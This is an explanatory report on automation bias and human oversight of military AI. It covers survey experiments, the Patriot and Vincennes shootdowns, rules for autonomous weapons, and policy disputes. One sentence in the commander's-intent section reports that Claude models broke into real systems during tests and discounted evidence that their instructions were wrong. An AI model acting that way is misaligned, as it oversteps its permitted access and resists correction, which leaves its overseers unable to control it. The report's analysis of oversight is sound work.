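Highly accurate software can make people less watchful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin take this to mean that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely.

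More accurate software can let through fewer errors even if its users check it less carefully. Suppose one program is wrong 5 per cent of the time and its wary users catch 60 per cent of the errors, while another is wrong 1 per cent of the time and its trusting users catch 20 per cent. The first leaves 20 uncaught errors in 1,000 cases and the second leaves eight. Users' trust becomes dangerous when conditions change. If the enemy finds a disguise that makes the better program wrong in 20 per cent of cases, its trusting users will let through 160 errors in 1,000 cases, where wary ones would have let through 80.

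Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. People can trust a machine too much in one situation and too little in another.

### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. The respondents learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by features such as the shape of the wing tips, and had five practice rounds with feedback. Then came ten test rounds, in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft:

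1. The respondent identified the aircraft as friendly or enemy.
2. In most rounds, the respondent then read a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, or as still in testing and training.
3. The respondent kept the first answer or switched. Unknown to the respondent, the survey chose at random whether the advice was right.

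People switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, and slightly more often in the harder rounds. Among those who got AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to overconfidence, since people who know a little about AI think they understand it but don't yet know its limits.

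Switching answers can be the right choice, because advice is partly meant to correct mistakes. The respondents also had good reason to defer, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance. Stronger evidence that knowledge helps comes from the people who had done badly in practice. In that group, the share of result-changing switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one rose from about half among those who knew least about AI to nearly 70 per cent among those who knew most.

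### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
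| Switched after any advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, out of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as the study counts it | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Elsewhere Kahn and colleagues give switching rates of 6.5 per cent for the cadets and 11.6 per cent for the public, and they don't reconcile these with the figures above. In both sets of figures, the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public. The cadets switched more often when the adviser was fully tested (8.5 per cent of occasions) than when it was not (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made almost no difference to them.

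Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public but just as prone to algorithm aversion. The finding on automation bias is reasonably well supported, though training may not be the cause. The cadets were already much better at the task, and someone who can see that the advice is wrong has less reason to follow it. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when few people had used a language model.

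The finding about aversion is much weaker. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice. That makes about 519 rounds with advice, close to the 516 on which the study bases its percentages. So "rejected right advice" seems to include every cadet who had already given the right answer, saw the AI agree, and kept that answer. To measure aversion, the researchers would need to count only the cadets whose first answer was wrong.

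Both surveys probably understate automation bias in a real headquarters, because people gave their own answers before they saw any advice, whereas an officer using Maven sees the yellow box and its label first. The surveys also could not measure errors of omission. The cadets, who identified aircraft for a tiny amount of course credit, were not tired or frightened, and their mistakes killed no one.

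### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An operator of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people. A Patriot radar also locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, these three incidents made up a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

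The Patriot crews were looking for missile attacks, which were very rare. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the first 30 days included nine ballistic missile attacks that the Patriots might have had to stop, and 41,000 aircraft flights. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks, so nearly a third of the alarms would have been friendly aircraft.

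In the first shootdown, the software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide. Tests had already shown that the Patriot could make this mistake, but nobody had fixed the fault or taught crews about it.

Commanders then tried to add a human check. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, who led the Army's later study of the crews, explains how the F-18 was lost anyway:

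1. Interference between radars made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare.
3. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.
4. The missile searched for its imaginary target and found the F-18.

The officer either did not know that "ready" would amount to an order to fire or forgot under pressure. The check depended on somebody understanding exactly what the machine would do next.

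Hawley, an engineering psychologist with 35 years' experience of the Patriot, blames a culture that had trusted the system uncritically since its apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army had since reduced the crews' training and experience, and the remaining training was mostly rote drills. A general summed up the crews' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

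Ding doubts that better crews would have helped much, because the crews had so little time and information with which to overrule the software. Hawley's own evidence partly supports this, since the Army now teaches crews to question the system's classifications, yet similar mistakes happened in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script. But training might have prevented the loss of the F-18, where the crew did not know what one command would do.

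### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computerised combat system, Aegis, had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a type of identification code that airliners use, but several of the crew believed it was descending towards them.

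The downing of Iran Air Flight 655 usually serves as the opposite of the Patriot shootdowns. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita contrast an Army that taught crews to trust the machine with a Navy that taught them to rely on their own judgement. They also write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, which goes too far. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff notes that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The crew overrode correct altitude data, not a correct identification of the aircraft.

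The inquiry was divided on whether correct data would have saved the airliner. Its investigating officer thought the captain might not have fired if he had used only the information from Aegis. The chairman thought the false reports of a descent were probably not decisive. An aircraft was flying straight at the ship without answering warnings, and the captain had less than four minutes to decide after learning of it.

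A team of doctors suggested that the crew, expecting an attack, had unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit. Later studies that Ding describes put more weight on overload and awkward displays. The screens showed height as a number but did not indicate whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive readings during a gunfight. An engineer on the project had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the mid-1970s. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and reused its old one for an American aircraft that was landing. In that case, a sailor who asked about the old number would have got the height of the wrong plane.

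Telling crews to trust their machines more, or less, would not have prevented both disasters, because the Patriot crews needed to doubt a wrong classification and the Vincennes crew needed to believe a correct altitude reading. The crews had a few minutes at most to decide, and their equipment made these mistakes easy to make.

### Remedies

Researchers understand the causes of automation bias better than its remedies. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin summarise, found that the most effective designs get users to think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations of the output work less reliably, and those that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

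Warnings alone may not do much either. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts for drivers who relied too heavily on its driver-assistance software. Drivers could choose to ignore some of the new safety features, and by the following April the American road-safety regulator was investigating whether the update worked.

Experience with a particular system should help if it includes the system's failures. Hawley recommends training on difficult cases so that crews learn when they can trust the machine and when they need to check its recommendations more carefully. The cadets paid attention to how thoroughly their adviser had been tested, which suggests that officers would also use accurate information about a system's reliability.

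Many of the faults that crews have to compensate for arise years earlier, when engineers design the system. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the campaign group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Ding wants users to help shape the software from the start. His positive example is the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when a surge of flights overloaded the US Air Force's planning tool and its engineers repaired it within 12 hours, with advice from the staff using it. This was a single 17-day operation, and a planning error might have sent an aircraft to the wrong airport, which is much easier to correct than a mistaken missile launch.

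### Checking reasoning unlike one's own

An officer can often check a machine's answer without understanding how the machine reached it. A cadet who can see the shape of a wing doesn't need to know how the algorithm classified the aircraft. Anyone who looked at the 2018 satellite picture of Minab could have noticed the football pitch. For factual questions like these, it matters little that the machine reasons differently from people. The difference can even help, because people are more likely to catch errors they wouldn't make themselves. For example, an ordinary Go player can see that a ring of KataGo's stones is about to be captured when KataGo rates it as safe.

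But the same player would lose badly by overruling KataGo everywhere else. A human supervisor might well have vetoed AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol. People who supervise a machine that is usually better than they are need to know where it is weak, and an enemy may discover a weakness before they do.

Plans are harder to check than labels. An officer can confirm that aircraft have enough fuel and that there is no cloud over the target, but not that an unusual route is better than the obvious one. A simulator can help compare the routes, but if the software recommends threatening a neighbouring country's cities, nobody can test that advice before following it.

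Language models add a further difficulty because they give written reasons for their recommendations. Those reasons can persuade an officer to trust a recommendation without checking it, even though they may not be what produced it. It would be safer for officers to record their own judgement on some cases before they see the machine's, as the people in the aircraft surveys did.

A force could also plant false nominations to find out how many its officers catch. Real mistakes would be too few to measure this, because at an error rate of 3 per cent a random 100 nominations contain only about three. If officers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate would probably lie between 46 and 74 per cent. That range is narrow enough to distinguish the two columns of the hypothetical example, provided the planted errors resemble the ones the enemy is causing that week.

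## Rules and organisation for delegated decisions

A headquarters can plant errors in a machine's output to learn how many of the machine's mistakes its officers catch. But officers cannot check some decisions, because they are made too fast or after jamming has cut the link. For those, the organisation has to decide beforehand what the machine may do and who is responsible for the result.

### Setting the limits

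Suppose the port's owner wants drones to hunt missile launchers near the coast road without a pilot. The order could set these limits:

- The drones may attack two named models of launcher and nothing else.
- They may attack only along ten kilometres of road with no village nearby.
- They may search only from two to three in the morning, during the curfew.
- Six drones go, with one warhead each.
- A drone that cannot confirm it is inside the permitted area disarms its warhead. If a picture of any strike shows something other than a launcher, the next six drones stay on the ground.
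- The drones run only the software version that passed the latest tests.
- A named colonel signs the order.

Several of these limits work even if the software is much worse than the owner thinks. If $r$ civilian lorries use the road each hour, the drones search for $t$ hours, and they mistake a share $e$ of the lorries for launchers, they will wrongly pick out $r\,t\,e$ lorries on average. Suppose snow, which the developers never tested, raises $e$ from 0.2 to 20 per cent:

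| Conditions | Lorries on the road | Share mistaken | Lorries wrongly picked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours by day, dry | 180 | 0.2% | 0.36 |
| Six hours by day, snow | 180 | 20% | 36 |
| One hour of curfew, snow | 2 | 20% | 0.4 |

The shorter, quieter search makes up for software that has become 100 times worse. Even by day, six warheads could hit at most six of the 36 lorries. The drawback is that a launcher that moves only by day is safe.

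Limiting where an AI may choose targets protects civilians only if the person who sets the limit picks an area without civilians. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. A New York Times investigation, described in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, found that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that AI then chose what to hit, apparently the propane tanks.

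### Testing after every change

The US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires tests showing that a weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It also requires senior officials to review the weapon again if its software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Under such a rule, a weapon's owner may need new approval if a neighbouring country starts parking its launchers beside silos, even if the software has not changed.

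The directive also requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly, which is hard to combine with careful testing. Suppose the neighbour changes its disguise every ten days and engineers need one day to write a correction. If testing takes two more days, the corrected software is useful for seven days out of ten. If testing and approval take two weeks, each correction is out of date before it is released.

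For weapons that shoot down drones, the Pentagon has leaned towards speed. Under an announcement reproduced in the St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the armed services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days. Skipping repeat reviews makes sense if nothing has changed, but it is hard to decide which changes are material because small differences can matter. The Go program KataGo, for example, could handle one ring of stones and still lose to a slightly different one.

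### Records and a named person

After an American strike in Kabul in 2021 hit the wrong target, investigators reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. War on the Rocks warns that this kind of learning stops if a machine nominates targets in a way no one can trace. To investigate a machine's mistake, people would need at least a record of the software version, the images and settings it used, the candidates it ranked lower, and how long the approving officer spent reviewing its choice.

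The Pentagon already requires similar records for software that AI helps to write. Under rules that took effect in September 2026, teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use, and a person must approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. With records like these, investigators could run the same pictures through the same version of a model a hundred times and count how often it makes the mistake, which they cannot do with an analyst.

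One person cannot fairly answer for everything, so each limit needs its own owner. The colonel who signed the drone order can answer for the choice of road and hour, the head of testing for the claim that the software misidentifies only 0.2 per cent of lorries, and whoever keeps the target list for its entries. Before the Minab strike, checking the intelligence behind the list was optional, so nobody was clearly responsible for it. Congressman Don Bacon told a 2025 hearing on the Pentagon's AI work that there was "too little clarity in who is responsible for what" (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026).

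### Commander's intent

Officers cannot list every limit for a human subordinate either, so they also state the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and limits that subordinates apply to events the plan did not foresee. The port owner's general might write, "Stop supplies reaching the garrison so that the neighbour negotiates, and keep its ally out of the war." A lieutenant whose orders list lorries as targets would then probably hold fire and ask on meeting a lorry that flies the ally's flag.

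This works because the lieutenant and the general have similar training, follow the same news and share a sense of what their country would tolerate. The drone order relies on none of that, so a list of limits will forbid some sensible actions and allow some disastrous ones. Stating the intent instead leaves more room for both good and bad judgement.

The American directive uses commander's intent only as a standard for people to judge a weapon by, and does not require the weapon to interpret that intent. For example, its definition of an "unintended engagement" includes harm to bystanders beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

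To be trusted with that, a machine would have to do five things:

1. In situations that the order did not foresee, it would have to reach the commander's own decision at least as often as a trained lieutenant does.
2. It would have to notice when the purpose has lapsed, for instance because talks have begun, and stop even though the order still permits attacks.
3. It would have to ask when it is unsure, and take the less drastic course if it cannot ask.
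4. It would have to stay within the fixed limits even when breaking them would serve the purpose.
5. It would have to do all this when the commander words the order differently, and after each software update.

An army could test whether lieutenants or a machine better match a general's decisions. The general writes down decisions for 100 invented situations, in half of which the written order conflicts with its purpose. The staff then give the same situations to the lieutenants and the machine. Suppose the lieutenants agree with the general 80 times and the machine 90 times. The machine may still be the worse choice if its ten errors are attacks the general would have forbidden, because these could do more harm than the lieutenants' 20 missed opportunities. Every copy of the machine may also make the same errors.

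Officers often ask subordinates to repeat the intent in their own words. A language model would do this fluently, but its words may not match its later actions, so the 100 decisions are better evidence. There is reason for caution about the second requirement, because the Claude models that broke into real systems during tests discounted evidence that their instructions were wrong.

### Where firms delegate

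A test like this measures only how well the machine decides, not how it reasons. Similarly, according to *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the 2026 introduction to a special issue of *Strategy Science*, in companies AI will take over strategic work where people can best measure its performance, not where the reasoning is deepest.

The essay separates two scales. One ranks tasks by the reasoning they need, from forecasting a trend to inventing a new kind of business. The other ranks the freedom that a firm gives the machine. At the bottom the machine summarises information like an analyst. Above that it recommends options, then makes recurring decisions within set bounds, such as adjusting prices, and at the top it commits the firm to major moves like a chief executive. Any task could in principle receive any amount of freedom, depending on four conditions:

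- Can the firm score decisions credibly and often?
- Can it contain or reverse errors?
- Can it state what a good result is without encouraging the machine to game the measure?
- Can it assign responsibility and audit what the machine did?

Decisions in war meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Decision | Scoring | Containing errors | Stating the goal | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
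| Shooting down missiles over open sea | Good, in trials | Fairly easy | Easy | Clear |
| Hunting launchers near a village | Partial, from pictures of the damage | Only through limits, and deaths are final | Partly possible | Clear if somebody signs |
| Threatening the neighbour's cities | Almost none | Very hard | Ministers may disagree | The government's alone |

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide military work by data and judgement, which roughly covers the first and third conditions. Reversibility and responsibility are useful additions, because a decision can be easy to score but impossible to undo.

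The essay's main example is algorithmic trading, where competition quickly led firms to hand decisions to machines once they could measure that machines did better. This makes the claim plausible, but the essay offers it as a framework and does not measure how much firms have delegated. Two studies in the same issue fit the pattern. In one, machine learning outperformed human decision makers at predicting how the stock market would react to company acquisitions, a task with many past cases to learn from. In the other, people who used a language model on strategic problems considered more factors in less depth and did not get better at predicting outcomes.

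The argument is a prediction about what organisations will do, and they may be wrong to do it. A headquarters can easily count strikes per day or minutes per plan, but it can seldom count the people it killed by mistake. If it delegates whatever scores well on speed and volume, it may hand over the decisions whose errors nobody sees.

### The American rules

The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon introduced that phrase in 2012 and kept it in the 2023 edition. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls the phrase a centrepiece of the American position at the UN. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the new edition missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the old one, and the Arms Control Association pointed out that it again left "appropriate levels" unexplained.

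The vagueness is deliberate, because a battery facing a salvo of missiles and a drone hunting targets near a village need different amounts of human judgement. But it also makes breaches of the rule very hard to prove. The directive's practical force comes from its approval procedure. Outside a few exemptions, such as supervised defences, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces use it. The deputy defence secretary can waive this requirement for urgent military need.

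A procedure also needs people to run it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that officials on four of them told the auditors their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects, some at an early stage, are too few to show how common these problems are. The staffing shortage is clearer. Military Times reports that the office responsible for those principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of its 64 planned measures were unfinished in April.

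On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The deadline seems to have passed without a public update, so the 2023 text is the latest public version, though the Pentagon may have written a new one and kept it private. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines each of those words but does not define predictability. It makes commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties but does not cover who answers for a mistaken strike.

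In the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April, AI starts actions and people monitor them, but commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of operations in their area, whatever tool they use. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, the doctrine says that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". That is a forecast in a planning document, and it does not exempt any weapon from the directive's reviews. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't supply them.

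Congress could set firmer limits by law, which a defence secretary cannot rewrite as they can a directive. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

The Pentagon also plans to bring the armed services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, an Autonomous Warfare Command. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced the plan in September. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, with a focus on rapidly building affordable uncrewed forces. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains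 that the president can create the command under existing law, but that the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate committee's version of the defence bill would set up a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests.

A single command could gather test results in one place and train officers to recognise the machines' weaknesses. But if its leaders are judged by how many drones they put into service, they have a reason to pass a weapon that an independent tester would fail.

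### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which made the language model in Maven, tried to set limits on its use. It insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon refused to accept restrictions from a supplier and labelled Anthropic a security risk. The Pentagon still uses models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company, as Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says* reports.

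Courts have split over the Pentagon's action. A federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September 2026, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

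Trump's June order applies the Pentagon's view to every supplier. It directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* describes these as companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products.

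The government has a good argument about predictability. If a supplier could switch off or alter a model during a war, every copy might change on the same day, and the officers' experience with it would no longer apply. Ministers, unlike companies, also answer to voters for a war. Anthropic's argument is about reliability, and a model's developer has usually tested it more than anyone else. The government should listen to the maker's evidence on how often the software mistakes a lorry for a launcher, but decide for itself whether to accept that error rate in a war. A contract could list the conditions in which the maker has tested the model and require a named official to sign for any use outside them, though a company might still refuse to sell on those terms.

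### Britain and Geneva

British defence officials are considering whether to drop their requirement that people always choose the targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, quotes one official saying that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries are having similar debates. If an enemy ignores the rule, keeping it may be a disadvantage, but that does not show that a machine would choose the right targets.

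An international agreement could bind adversaries too. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend the next two years drafting rules. Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*, an Arabic newspaper report, says that about 100 countries supported negotiating binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel held that existing law was enough. Those three were able to block the majority because the treaty's parties decide by consensus.

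The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. It is still unclear whether the result will bind anyone. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a significant achievement, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". In October, 163 countries had backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. These countries could write a treaty outside the convention, where no single government has a veto, but the countries that objected in Geneva would probably not join.

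### Prohibition

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and those whose effects nobody can predict. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons if they had limits on their targets, area and duration, and a working way to switch them off.

The case for banning machines that target people is strongest where a person's legal status can change in seconds. A fighter who drops a rifle and raises both hands is protected by law, and recognising the surrender may depend on reading a gesture in context. With a ban, nobody has to prove that software can do this reliably. A ban would also prevent the same software fault in thousands of machines from killing people in thousands of places. But it would have greater drawbacks if machines came to recognise surrender better than frightened soldiers do.

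Banning unpredictable weapons is harder, because a weapon that its engineers can predict may surprise its crew or the enemy. Inspectors would also struggle to verify either ban, since a software update could make a legal drone illegal. Neither ban would cover software such as Lavender, which put names on a list while people ordered the strikes.

### Human approval of each strike

Requiring an officer's approval before a machine fires keeps an identifiable person responsible and lets an opponent draw conclusions from a decision to hold fire. It makes decisions more reliable only where the officer can see something the machine missed. Approval is impossible when a drone has lost its communications link, and is often too slow against incoming missiles.

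It also gives little protection if approvals become a formality. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision, which assumes that one person makes them all in turn. Fifty officers working in parallel around the clock would have about 72 minutes each, so a government that wants real approvals can employ more officers or accept fewer strikes. A cap on approvals per officer per hour would be easier to enforce than a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

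War on the Rocks proposes that a second AI system also challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds before an officer sees it. The second system could point out the football pitch or the ceasefire talks. It would need to be built by different developers using different data, or it might miss the same things as the first.

### Limits set in advance

A commander who sets limits in advance needs to predict only the worst the machine could do within them, not every choice it will make. This is the most practical way to deal with unreliable software, as the case of the six warheads shows. It also lets people supervise when they have time to think, because they review a few limits each morning instead of hundreds of strikes.

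However, the enemy can learn the limits and operate just outside them. Limits also go out of date, and two countries' limits can conflict, as those of the patrol drones and the coastal batteries did. The owner can make such a conflict less likely by telling the neighbour some of its limits, such as a line that its drones will not cross.

There is more agreement about limits on autonomous weapons than one would expect from the arguments in Geneva. The Red Cross would allow these weapons to attack objects within set limits. The American directive requires them to complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator before continuing. The Red Cross and the United States still disagree about whether such limits should be law, and about weapons that target people.

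### Wide autonomy

Supporters of wide autonomy expect that jamming and the speed of combat will leave people no useful role in most engagements. They can also argue that machines do not panic, and that a force that holds back better software may lose more soldiers and kill more civilians. This would be a strong argument if machines had proved more reliable than crews against an enemy trying to fool them. Trials can provide some of that proof, but they cannot test disguises the enemy has not yet invented.

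A government could build a track record by starting with decisions that are easy to score and widening the limits as results come in. That would help more with reliability than with predictability, since the neighbour could not tell whether a cabinet or a program had decided on a strike. Supervisors would be able only to watch, and might not be able to do even that once the link fails. Under the April doctrine, the commander would still be responsible, which gives a careful commander a strong reason to set narrower limits than the rules require.
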